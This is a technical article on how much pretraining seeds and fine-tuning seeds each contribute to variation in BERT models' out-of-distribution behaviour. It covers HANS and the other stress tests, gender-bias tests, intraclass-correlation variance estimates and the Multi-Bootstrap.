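# How much pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds each contribute to variation in out-of-distribution behavior

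## The two sources of randomness in a fine-tuned model

Most language models in practical use go through at least two rounds of training. The first is pretraining, a much longer round in which a neural network learns to predict words in a very large body of text. The second is fine-tuning, in which it learns a particular task from a smaller set of examples. Both rounds depend on random numbers. When researchers repeat the training and change only those numbers, the resulting models score nearly the same on ordinary tests, but some behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. A small body of research examines how much of that difference comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning.

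### What each seed fixes

Many of the early experiments used BERT, a language model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, using two tasks. The first was to recover a randomly chosen 15% of the words, most of which were replaced with a placeholder. The second was to judge whether one passage followed another in the source. The network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts a little after each batch of text. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 110 million weights, and BERT-large has 340 million. A checkpoint is the saved set of weights at some point in training, here usually the end of pretraining.

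A program generates its random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The pretraining seed determines the small random values that all the weights have before training and the order in which the network receives the text. The two seem to matter about equally for how well pretraining goes. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the final loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. These are rough estimates because there were only five models per condition. Varying either one gave nearly as much spread as varying both, so it looks as if any small disturbance is enough to put a run on a different path.

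Fine-tuning starts from the checkpoint and goes on adjusting all of its weights. The one new part is an output layer, which turns the network's internal activations into an answer. To sort inputs into three classes, BERT-base needs an output layer of 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights. Pretraining supplies no values for these, so they start out random. The fine-tuning seed fixes those starting values and the order of the fine-tuning examples. (Some models give their answers as ordinary text and need no new layer. For them, the fine-tuning seed fixes only the order.)

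Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT-large was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times from the same pretrained checkpoint and kept the model that did best on held-out data. Each run shuffled the data differently and started with a new output layer, so the fine-tuning seed varied while the pretraining seed stayed fixed.

### Testing on familiar and unfamiliar data

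In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis ("entailment"), rules it out ("contradiction") or leaves it open ("neutral"). *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, the standard collection of such pairs, which contains 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. Annotators read a sentence and wrote three more: one that had to be true if the first was true, one that might be true, and one that could not be true.

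The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model may answer "entailment" because it tracks who paid whom, or only because the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the hypothesis no longer follows, but a model that only matches words will still answer "entailment". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives this example and reports that, among the almost 393,000 training pairs in MNLI, word matching gives the right answer in 2,158 and the wrong one in 261. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle those by learning a second trick about the word "not". Training on MNLI therefore does very little to discourage word matching.

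An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples from a different source. Even a change of topic counts as OOD, so MNLI includes a mild OOD test: its training data covers five genres, and its "mismatched" test set covers five others. BERT-large scores 85.9% on the mismatched set and 86.7% on the genres in the training data. The tests that distinguish models are stress tests, which researchers design so that a shortcut that works on the training data fails or can be detected.

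D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the underlying problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training recipe is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on in-distribution data. Nothing in the recipe favors the model that tracks who paid whom, so something arbitrary, such as a seed, determines which model it returns.

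Besides MNLI, four test sets recur in the experiments that follow.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS to test whether models rely on word matching or two narrower versions of that shortcut. Its 30,000 sentence pairs come from templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%.

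Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, started from the mistakes of a strong MNLI model and wrote programs that generate more inputs of the kinds it got wrong. The six kinds are antonyms, numerical reasoning, word overlap, negation, length mismatch and spelling errors. Some of the constructions are very simple. For word overlap, the program adds "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct label.

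Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) introduced STS-B, an ordinary benchmark, in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*. A model rates how close two sentences are in meaning, from 0 to 5, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and those of human judges. Researchers can use STS-B in a stress test by fine-tuning a model on it and then giving the model extra sentences. D'Amour and colleagues checked whether such a model rates "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and whether these gaps track the share of women in each profession in US employment statistics.

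Winogender tests for the same shortcut in pronouns. For *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues wrote 720 sentences about 60 occupations. In one, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger even though "she" (or "he", or "they") knew it was too late. The pronoun refers to the paramedic in every version, so a model whose answer changes with the pronoun is relying on gender. Rudinger and colleagues note that the test can reveal such a bias but can't show that a model has none. *WinoPron* (2024) adds that the original analysis treats different grammatical cases of a pronoun, such as "he" and "him", as equivalent.

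### One hundred runs from one checkpoint

In the first results on HANS, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and reported 0% accuracy on subject-object swaps, the pairs in which the hypothesis exchanges the doer and the receiver of an action. This suggested that BERT, fine-tuned in the usual way, can't classify these pairs correctly.

Later that year McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, repeated the fine-tuning 100 times. Every run began from the same public BERT-base checkpoint and made three passes through the MNLI training set. Only the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples differed. The 100 models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's held-out data, but their scores on subject-object swaps ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The earlier 0% was a correct measurement of one model, at the bottom of this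 range.

The spread was largest among pairs where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it. HANS has five kinds of such pairs.

| Kind of pair | Illustration (the hypothesis does not follow) | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The nurse called the pilot → The pilot called the nurse | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
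| Prepositional phrase | The nurse by the pilot saw the guard → The guard saw the pilot | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Relative clause | The cooks saw the guard who the nurse advised → The guard saw the nurse | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Conjunction | The cooks saw the guard and the nurse → The guard saw the nurse | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | The guard was stopped by the nurse → The guard stopped the nurse | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

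How much a seed matters depends partly on the test. All 100 models failed on the problems in the passive row, so the seed made almost no difference there. It also made little difference where word matching gives the right answer. On those problems, every model averaged 93% or more for each of HANS's three shortcuts. Fine-tuning seeds mattered most on problems that this checkpoint could learn to solve but didn't reliably.

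McCoy and colleagues suspected that training can settle on many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that small random differences determine which one a run reaches. Their experiment varied both components of the fine-tuning seed at once, so it can't show which matters more.

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) measured the effects of the output layer's starting values and the data order separately. It used one set of seeds for each and ran every combination, 25 by 25 on each of three small datasets and 15 by 15 on a larger one, for a total of 2,100 fine-tuning runs of BERT-large. On RTE, a small inference dataset, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 points over all runs. The standard deviation averaged 6.6 points among runs with the same starting values and 6.7 among runs with the same data order. The other datasets gave similar results,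 and the paper concluded that the two sources contribute comparably. That seems right, even though the new output layer holds only 2,048 weights, 0.0006% of the model. But holding either source fixed removes hardly any of the spread, which suggests that most of it comes from particular pairings of starting values and data order.

This result applies only loosely to HANS. Dodge and colleagues scored their models on ordinary validation sets, which are in-distribution. On the three small datasets, some runs also failed, scoring about as well as a model that always gives the most common answer, and those failures account for part of the variance. None of the 100 MNLI models failed this way. They all learned the task they were trained on, but differed in what else they learned.

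### What one checkpoint cannot show

Each study started all of its runs from a single checkpoint, so the pretraining seed never changed.

Suppose Google had pretrained BERT-base a second time with another seed, and someone had fine-tuned the new checkpoint 100 times as well. The new models might again average 19% on subject-object swaps with the same wide spread, or they might average 60% and hardly vary. We can't tell which is more likely from the existing 100 runs, because they all started from the same checkpoint. Even a thousand runs would only give a more precise average for that checkpoint. McCoy and colleagues guessed that models might vary even more if the pretraining were also repeated, but they had no way to check.

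Most researchers download a public BERT checkpoint instead of pretraining their own, mainly because pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning. A fine-tuning run takes at most about an hour on one of Google's Cloud TPU machines. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), who pretrained BERT-base 25 times for *The MultiBERTs*, needed about four and a half days on 16 TPU chips for each run. As a result, a large literature on BERT is based on only a handful of checkpoints.

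Sellam and colleagues distinguish an artifact, which is one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it. The procedure includes the architecture, training data, scheme for choosing initial weights, and loss, and it would give a different model with each new seed. Because training happens in two rounds, the distinction applies twice. One fine-tuned model is an artifact of the procedure "fine-tune this checkpoint on MNLI", and the 100 runs describe that procedure well. But the checkpoint is itself an artifact of BERT's pretraining procedure, and all 100 runs start from the same one. "BERT fails on subject-object swaps" could therefore be a claim about one model, about the models one is likely to get from one checkpoint, or about the whole procedure, including pretraining. The 2019 experiments refuted the claim about the checkpoint but did not settle the one about the whole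 procedure.

Filling the gap requires pretraining several times, fine-tuning several times from each checkpoint, and comparing the variation between checkpoints with the variation among models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. Few groups have done this. As recently as November 2026, Yang and Park wrote in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* that it was poorly understood whether pretraining differences fade, last or grow during fine-tuning.

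When two models trained with the same recipe behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, how much of the difference comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning?

One reason to separate the two sources is to explain the variation. If most of it comes from pretraining, the cause must be something already in the checkpoints before fine-tuning, and researchers can look for it there. If most of it comes from fine-tuning, models fine-tuned from identical checkpoints can still diverge, and researchers can look for the cause in the comparatively short run of fine-tuning updates.

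The other reason is practical, because people who test a single checkpoint want to know whether the result applies to others. If pretraining seeds have little effect, a careful test of one checkpoint, with enough fine-tuning runs, is good evidence about the next checkpoint from the same recipe. But if the effect is large, a developer who retrains the model with a new pretraining seed needs to test it again, even if every ordinary benchmark score stays the same.

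## How repeated runs divide the variance between the two seeds

When researchers fine-tune several checkpoints several times each and give every resulting model the same test, the scores are nested, meaning that each fine-tuning run belongs to one checkpoint and has no counterpart among the runs from the other checkpoints. Statisticians have long had methods for such data. The central quantity is the intraclass correlation coefficient, which Ronald Fisher introduced to study how much siblings resemble each other (Atenafu, Hamid and colleagues, *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient*, 2012). Here each checkpoint corresponds to a family, and the models fine-tuned from it correspond to siblings.

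### The two variances

The usual model writes each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + effect of the pretraining seed + deviation of the fine-tuning run

The overall mean is the average score of all the models the recipe could produce. A checkpoint's expected score is the average over all the fine-tuning runs that could start from it. The effect of the pretraining seed is that expected score minus the overall mean, and a run's deviation is its own score minus its checkpoint's expected score. If the overall mean is 31% and a checkpoint's expected score is 40%, its pretraining seed has an effect of +9 points. A run from that checkpoint that scores 44% has a deviation of +4 points.

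The law of total variance, a general rule of probability, then splits the variance of the scores in two:

total variance = variance of the checkpoints' expected scores + average variance among runs from the same checkpoint

The between-pretraining variance, B, is the variance of the checkpoints' expected scores. The within-pretraining variance, W, is the average variance among runs from the same checkpoint. The total variance is exactly B + W for any score distribution with finite variance.

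The pretraining share is B / (B + W), which statisticians call the intraclass correlation. It equals the correlation between the scores of two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. If the share is near 1, one model's score closely predicts the score of another model from that checkpoint. If the share is 0, one model's score is no more useful for predicting the other's than the score of a model from a different checkpoint.

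Variance is measured in squared units, so checkpoints can account for a modest share of it and still differ substantially. If they account for 20% of the total variance, the standard deviation between checkpoints is half the standard deviation among runs from one checkpoint.

### A small grid worked through

Nobody can observe B and W directly, because that would take unlimited checkpoints and unlimited runs. Researchers estimate them from a grid. Here is an invented one, with three checkpoints, four fine-tuning runs each, and scores in percent:

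| Checkpoint | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 24 | 22 | 26 | 23 |
| B | 40 | 44 | 36 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 30 | 34 | 26 | 30 | 30 |

The calculation starts with the spread within each row. The runs from checkpoint A differ from their average by −3, +1, −1 and +3 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 20. The other two rows give 32 each, for a total of 84. Twelve runs minus three estimated averages leaves nine degrees of freedom, so the mean square within checkpoints is 84 / 9 = 9.33.

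The three checkpoint averages differ from the overall average of 31 by −8, +9 and −1 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 146. Each average is taken over four runs, so the sum of squares between checkpoints is 4 × 146 = 584. Dividing by two degrees of freedom (three averages minus one) gives a mean square between checkpoints of 292.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain what these numbers estimate by imagining that someone repeats the whole experiment endlessly, with new groups and new measurements each time. With n runs per checkpoint, the mean square within checkpoints would average out at W, and the mean square between checkpoints at nB + W. Solving for the two variances gives the estimates:

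- W ≈ mean square within = 9.33
- B ≈ (mean square between − mean square within) / n = (292 − 9.33) / 4 = 70.67

The estimated pretraining share of the variance is therefore 70.67 / (70.67 + 9.33) = 0.88. The standard deviation in this grid is about 8.4 points between checkpoints and 3.1 points among runs from the same checkpoint.

Papers often report only the ratio of the two mean squares, F, which here is 292 / 9.33 = 31.3. That is enough to recover the share, because dividing the estimates through by the mean square within gives

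pretraining share = (F − 1) / (F − 1 + n)

and (31.3 − 1) / (31.3 − 1 + 4) is again 0.88. If the pretraining seed had no effect, both mean squares would estimate W and F would come out near 1. By chance it can fall below 1, which makes the estimated share negative, and it is common to treat such a result as zero.

A large F is evidence that the pretraining seed has some effect, but F also grows with the number of runs per checkpoint, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect on its own. When B and W are equal, F is around 5 with four runs per checkpoint and around 21 with twenty. F values from grids with different numbers of runs per checkpoint are therefore comparable only after they are converted to shares.

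### Why averages exaggerate the effect of pretraining

The variance of the checkpoint averages includes some fine-tuning noise as well as the effect of pretraining. In the grid above, that variance is 146 / 2 = 73, while the estimated pretraining variance is 70.67. The difference of 2.33 is W / n, the fine-tuning noise that remains after averaging four runs from each checkpoint.

The excess is small here only because the runs from each checkpoint agree so closely. If they had a standard deviation of 17 points, as the hundred runs of McCoy and colleagues did on subject-object swaps, averages of four runs would have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, and so a variance of about 73, even if all the checkpoints were equally good. Fine-tuning noise alone could then explain averages as far apart as 23, 40 and 30, F would be about 1, and the estimated share would be about 0.

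Sellam and colleagues checked for this problem when they measured gender bias in pronoun resolution on Winogender, using a correlation as the bias score. They had 25 BERT checkpoints with five runs each, and the checkpoints' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.11. To estimate how much spread would arise if pretraining had no effect, they pooled all the runs and drew random sets of five, regardless of checkpoint. The averages of these sets had a standard deviation of 0.05. Because 0.11 is well above 0.05, they concluded that most of the variance came from differences between checkpoints.

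### Why the number of pretraining seeds limits precision

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned five BERT-large checkpoints 20 times each on MNLI and reported F = 4.95 for accuracy on HANS. Two captions in their paper invert the ratio, but the main text is correct. The formula puts the pretraining share of the variance at 3.95 / 23.95, or 16%.

*Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* (Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues, 2024) gives an interval for the true share. The interval is exact if the checkpoint effects and the run deviations are both normally distributed and the run deviations have the same variance for every checkpoint. Under these assumptions, the observed F follows an F distribution multiplied by a factor that depends only on the true share and n. The ends of a 95% interval come from dividing the observed F by the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles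 of that F distribution and converting each result to a share with the formula above.

For five checkpoints and 100 runs, the degrees of freedom are 4 and 95, and the percentiles are about 2.92 and 0.120.

- Lower end: 4.95 / 2.92 = 1.70, and 0.70 / 20.70 = 3%
- Upper end: 4.95 / 0.120 = 41.2, and 40.2 / 60.2 = 67%

So the data are compatible with the pretraining seed accounting for anywhere from almost none to two thirds of the variance on HANS. Even this wide interval may be too narrow, because D'Amour and colleagues thought their data probably did not meet the assumptions of a valid F-test and gave p-values only for a sense of scale.

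The 100 models come from only five pretraining seeds. Extra fine-tuning runs make the estimates of those five checkpoints' expected scores more precise, but they add no information about what a sixth checkpoint would be like. Even when the five values are exact, a standard deviation estimated from them is imprecise. The true one could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The table shows what other grids would have given with the same estimated share of 16%.

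| Checkpoints | Runs per checkpoint | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 3% to 67% |
| 5 | unlimited | 7% to 62% |
| 25 | 4 | 0% to 40% |
| 25 | 20 | 9% to 30% |

Even unlimited fine-tuning runs per checkpoint would barely have narrowed the interval. Spreading the same 100 runs over 25 checkpoints would have narrowed it considerably, but its lower end would then reach zero, because four runs per checkpoint are too few to distinguish a small effect from none. Yang and Park used small models pretrained on a synthetic task, with 43 randomly chosen checkpoints and ten runs for each. Their F statistic of 28.9 implies that differences between checkpoints account for 74% of the variance, with an interval of roughly 64% to 82% by the same method.

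Mondal and colleagues note that researchers more often use a simpler interval, the estimate plus or minus a margin, even though it is known to perform poorly. For the HANS data, one common version would run from −5% to 38%. That range includes impossible negative values and leaves out much of the range that the exact method allows.

The estimate also tends to be too low when there are few checkpoints. Atenafu and colleagues simulated data with a known share and computed the usual estimate 5,000 times per setting. With ten groups and a true share of 50%, the estimates averaged 47% when the group effects were normal and 44% when they came from a skewed distribution. These errors are small next to a 64-point interval, but averaging the shares from many small studies doesn't remove them.

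### What strains the model

W is an average over checkpoints, and the variation between runs may differ a lot from one checkpoint to another. In another of Yang and Park's grids, with seven checkpoints and 14 runs each, the gap between the best and worst run was 0.03 for one checkpoint and 0.21 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some difference is almost inevitable with accuracy scores, because models that score close to 0% or 100% have little room to vary. The estimates of B and W remain valid on average as long as every checkpoint has the same number of runs, but the exact interval is no longer justified. A single share also hides that the fine-tuning seed hardly matters for some checkpoints and matters a great deal for others.

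The share also depends on how the checkpoints were chosen. The model treats them as a random sample, but Yang and Park picked those seven to cover the whole range from very good to very bad, which inflates B. The share was 90% for those seven (F = 125) and 74% for the 43 checkpoints drawn at random. The lower figure is the better guide to the effect of an ordinary new pretraining seed.

Variance is also a poor summary when scores have two peaks. Suppose every run either learns a certain construction and scores 60%, or misses it and scores 0%. Resulting success rates are 30% for runs from half of the checkpoints and 70% for runs from the other half. The expected scores are then 18% and 42%, so B = 12² = 144 and W = 0.3 × 0.7 × 60² = 756. The pretraining share is only 16%, even though a favorable pretraining seed more than doubles the chance of success. The success rate of each checkpoint is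 more informative here than the share. Such scores also clearly violate the normality assumption behind the interval.

Finite test sets also add noise. On 1,000 independent examples, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. All the models in a grid are scored on the same test, so some of this noise raises or lowers every score together and doesn't affect either variance. But a checkpoint may happen to do better on the particular examples in the test. If the models fine-tuned from it share that advantage, the noise counts toward B, and additional fine-tuning runs won't average it away. This problem is probably small for HANS, which has 30,000 examples, although examples from the same template are too similar to count as independent. Winogender covers only 60 occupations, so a bias score based on them is much more vulnerable to this noise.

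Finally, a seed's share of the variance can be large even when the total variance is tiny. D'Amour and colleagues tested the same 100 models on MNLI's mismatched set, the ordinary test with other genres, and found F = 20.18, which gives a pretraining share of 49%, three times the share on HANS. But all 100 models scored between 83.8% and 84.7%, so the differences due to pretraining are only a few tenths of a point. Comparing shares across tests therefore also requires the two standard deviations.

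### Reusing the same fine-tuning seeds

In a nested grid, run 1 from checkpoint A has nothing to do with run 1 from checkpoint B. In a crossed design, researchers reuse one list of fine-tuning seeds for every checkpoint, so that all the runs in a column of the grid share a seed. A column can then have an effect of its own:

score = overall mean + effect of the pretraining seed + effect of the fine-tuning seed + remainder

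The remainder includes any interaction, meaning that a fine-tuning seed suits one checkpoint and not another.

Suppose the invented grid came from a crossed design. Its columns average 30, 34, 28 and 32, so the second fine-tuning seed looks better than the third. These column differences account for 60 of the 84 units of squared distance within checkpoints, and the remainder accounts for 24. Dividing by three and six degrees of freedom gives mean squares of 20 and 4. The variance estimates become 72 for the pretraining seed, 5.33 for the fine-tuning seed and 4 for the remainder.

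The nested formula gave 70.67 for the pretraining seed, which is slightly too low for crossed data. A good fine-tuning seed raises every checkpoint's average equally, so it can't create differences between checkpoints, but the nested formula subtracts its effect as if it did. Liljequist and colleagues call this formula misleading when columns have systematic effects like this. The error is small in the example, where the pretraining seed's share is 0.88 by the nested formula and 0.89 by the crossed one. It would be larger if some fine-tuning seeds were much better than others for every checkpoint.

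Starting values for a new output layer that work well with one checkpoint have no obvious advantage with the next, because the layer reads internal activations that differ between checkpoints. A crossed design makes it possible to check this by comparing the column mean square with the remainder (here 20 / 4 = 5).

A crossed design can also separate sources of variance within pretraining. Yang and Park pretrained one model for each of the 100 pairings of ten sets of initial weights with ten data orders. With only one run per pair, though, the variance left after accounting for the separate effects of weights and data order includes both their interaction and any other randomness in training. Separating those would take repeated runs of the same pair.

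### The Multi-Bootstrap

Often researchers want to know something else: whether one recipe is better than another on average, given that they have only some of the possible seeds and a limited test. Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap for this purpose. A bootstrap estimates how far off an average might be by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data at hand and watching how much the average changes. The Multi-Bootstrap does this for pretraining seeds and test examples together. With 25 checkpoints, it works as follows:

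1. Draw 25 pretraining seeds at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some come up more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw test examples in the same way, as many as the test contains.
3. Score each drawn checkpoint on the drawn examples. If it has several fine-tuning runs, score all of them and take the average.
4. Average over the drawn checkpoints to get one bootstrap estimate.
5. Repeat the procedure many times (Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions). The spread of the estimates approximates the uncertainty of the original average.

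Every model answers every example, so seeds and examples form a crossed design and the individual results are not independent. Standard bootstrap theory doesn't cover such results, but Sellam and colleagues proved that the method still gives the right distribution of errors when there are many seeds and many examples.

The bootstrap underestimates the standard error when there are few seeds. Resampling only the three checkpoint averages in the invented grid, and not the test examples, gives a standard error of 4.0 points, compared with 4.9 from the usual formula. For m checkpoints, the bootstrap variance is (m − 1) / m times the usual estimate, so it is a third too small for three checkpoints but only 4% too small for 25.

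The method has a paired and an unpaired form. The paired form suits a change that researchers can apply to each existing checkpoint, and each draw uses the same seeds and examples for the versions with and without the change. Sellam and colleagues used it to compare five BERT models after one million pretraining steps with the same five after two million. Average accuracy on MNLI rose from 83.7% to 84.4%. The bootstrap estimates for the two versions overlapped heavily, but they rose and fell together, and the difference between them had the wrong sign in less than 0.1% of draws. That fraction is the p-value, and it is probably too low for conclusions about new pretraining seeds, because there were only five. Even if all five models improved, that would happen by chance one time in 32 if each model were equally likely to improve or get worse.

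If the two recipes have separate checkpoints, their seeds can't be paired, so the unpaired form draws seeds independently for each recipe and keeps only the test examples in common. It assumes that the errors caused by the seeds are uncorrelated, which is cautious unless the true correlation is negative. Sellam and colleagues used it to test a remedy for gender bias, pretraining on text with randomly swapped pronouns. They compared 25 checkpoints that had received this text only in a short extra round of pretraining with 25 new ones trained on it from the start. Bias on Winogender was lower in the new group, 0.19 against 0.26, but with p = 0.13 the difference could easily be chance. Ignoring either source of uncertainty would have made the result look much firmer, because p fell to 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds and to 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations.

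When Sellam and colleagues compare their models with a single model, such as Google's original BERT checkpoint, they treat that model's score as fixed and resample only their own models. The result therefore applies only to that particular model and may not hold for others trained with the same procedure.

None of these forms divides the variance between the two seeds. Step 3 averages over the fine-tuning runs, which makes it impossible to tell a real difference between checkpoints from leftover fine-tuning noise. Checkpoint averages of 23, 40 and 30 give the same standard error whether the fine-tuning runs within each checkpoint differ by 3 points or by 17, although the pretraining seed's share of the variance is 0.88 in the first case and about 0 in the second.

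## BERT models pretrained and fine-tuned many times: scores on stress tests

In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues varied the pretraining seed, which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had not done in their hundred-run experiment. They pretrained BERT-large five times on the same books and Wikipedia text, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each checkpoint 20 times on each of MNLI, STS-B and pronoun resolution. In 2021 Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs, 25 checkpoints of the smaller BERT-base, and fine-tuned five models from each checkpoint on similar tasks.

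Taken at face value, the two studies disagree. The first attributes about 16% of the variance on HANS to pretraining, while the second implies a share of at least two thirds, and possibly close to 100%, on Winogender. The studies used different tests, model sizes, and methods for the second round of training.

### Five checkpoints of BERT-large on MNLI

On MNLI itself, the 100 models' accuracy varied by about one point on the genres in the training data and by slightly less on other genres. Their accuracy was around 84%, a point or two below that of Google's own BERT-large. The models differed much more clearly on most of the stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues used HANS and the six kinds of test from Naik and colleagues, and summarized each result by F.

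The paper gives p-values only for a sense of scale, but they confirm that its table captions have the F ratio upside down. With 4 and 95 degrees of freedom, F = 4.95 corresponds to p = 0.001, the value in the table. If the ratio were the one in the captions, the degrees of freedom would be swapped and p would be about 0.06.

The paper doesn't report shares, so the shares and intervals below are calculated from its F values using the earlier formulas. The last column gives the rank correlation between the models' scores on each test and their accuracy on MNLI's training genres. A correlation of 1 means the 100 models rank in the same order on both, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

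| Test | F | Pretraining share | 95% interval | Rank correlation with MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, training genres | 1.71 | 3% | 0% to 40% | – |
| MNLI, other genres | 20.18 | 49% | 23% to 89% | 0.11 |
| HANS | 4.95 | 16% | 3% to 67% | 0.07 |
| Length mismatch | 4.83 | 16% | 3% to 66% | 0.33 |
| Word overlap | 9.99 | 31% | 11% to 80% | 0.08 |
| Numerical reasoning | 12.02 | 36% | 13% to 83% | 0.18 |
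| Antonyms | 15.46 | 42% | 18% to 86% | 0.05 |
| Negation | 19.62 | 48% | 22% to 89% | 0.17 |
| Spelling errors | 25.11 | 55% | 28% to 91% | 0.40 |

The pretraining seed seems to have had some effect on every stress test, but it never accounted for nearly all of the variance. On HANS, the standard deviation between checkpoints was a bit less than half of that between runs from the same checkpoint. On spelling errors, it was slightly larger than that between runs.

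The data can't do much to support an explanation for the order of the rows, because the intervals for HANS and spelling errors overlap over a wide range. One guess is that fine-tuning does little to change how a model reads misspelled words, since MNLI contains few of them, so the effects of pretraining may remain almost intact. HANS scores depend on whether the model relies on matching words, and the hundred runs from one checkpoint showed that fine-tuning can determine this almost arbitrarily. The shares also change when the same 100 models take a slightly different test. All but two of the stress tests have a second version with sentences from the other MNLI genres. On that version, the share is 41% instead of 55% for spelling errors and 24% instead of 42% for antonyms. The share for negation barely changes, at 46%.

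The oddest results are those for the two ordinary test sets, 3% and 49%. Each set has about 10,000 sentence pairs, so an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of nearly 0.4 points from the choice of examples alone. Part of the 49% may therefore only reflect some models doing slightly better on a few dozen of those particular pairs. The true share could also be the same for both test sets, since both intervals include every value from 23% to 40%.

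Because the rank correlations are low, a model picked for its high ordinary score may not do especially well on a stress test. Suppose a developer trains 100 models and keeps the one with the highest MNLI accuracy. If scores are roughly normal, that model's MNLI accuracy is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.07, its HANS score would on average be less than 0.2 standard deviations above the mean, around the 57th percentile. On spelling errors, where the correlation is 0.40, it would be at about the 84th percentile.

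Part of this weakness is unavoidable, because when 100 models score within a point of each other on MNLI, their order is largely noise. The correlations show that, within one recipe, MNLI accuracy is nearly useless for finding the seeds that do well on HANS. Accuracy could still be related to robustness in general, and a model with 90% accuracy on MNLI might well do better on all of these tests than one with 84%.

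### Gender stereotypes before and after fine-tuning

The other two tasks test for reliance on gender stereotypes. Webster, Wang and colleagues designed them in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020). For STS-B, they built the sentence pairs from the 276 test sentences that begin with "A man" or "A woman" and contain no other gendered word. The bias score is the correlation, across professions, between the share of women in the profession and the gap in a model's similarity ratings for the two genders.

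To study how the models handle pronouns, researchers trained them on OntoNotes, a collection of texts annotated to show which expressions refer to the same thing. They then tested the models on Winogender, whose bias score measures how closely a model's tendency to link "she" to a profession follows the share of women in that profession.

| Task | Score on the ordinary test | Bias score | F for the bias score | Pretraining share | 95% interval |
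|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 9.66 | 30% | 10% to 80% |
| Pronoun resolution | 0.960 to 0.965 | 0.26 to 0.51 | 7.91 | 26% | 8% to 76% |

The shares and intervals are again calculated from the published F values. As with MNLI, the ordinary scores were almost constant while the bias scores varied a lot, and the two were only weakly related, with rank correlations of 0.21 for STS-B and 0.08 for pronouns. Some models were therefore less biased without being less accurate, but nobody could have found them from the accuracy figures.

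D'Amour and colleagues observed that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint tended to cluster, especially in pronoun resolution. About a quarter of the variance in pronoun bias lay between checkpoints and three quarters within them, so the clusters were visible but wide. Knowing which of the five checkpoints a model came from would have made predictions of its bias somewhat more accurate, but they would still often have been wrong.

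They also tested the five checkpoints, before any fine-tuning, on StereoSet, a benchmark by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy. Each item offers three ways to complete a text: one fits a stereotype, one goes against it and one makes no sense. The overall score, from 0 to 100, is higher when a model avoids the meaningless option and chooses the other two equally often. The five checkpoints differed by up to 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard at the time, even though those models differed in size, architecture and training data.

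The StereoSet result is easier to interpret than the others because the checkpoints were not fine-tuned. Their scores can differ only because of the pretraining seed and the finite number of test examples. The pretraining seed evidently changes what a checkpoint learns about gender, race, religion and professions, but the scores don't show how much of this difference remains after fine-tuning. StereoSet and the two bias tests measure different things, and five checkpoints are too few to tell whether those with the worst StereoSet scores also produced the most biased models after fine-tuning.

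### Twenty-five checkpoints of BERT-base

The MultiBERTs were an attempt to provide more than five checkpoints. The 25 pretraining runs used the same architecture, text, code and settings, and differed only in the pretraining seed. Each ran for two million steps with 256 sequences per step. For each checkpoint, the ordinary benchmark experiments, including five repetitions and a search for good settings, took another 208 hours on GPUs and eight on TPUs.

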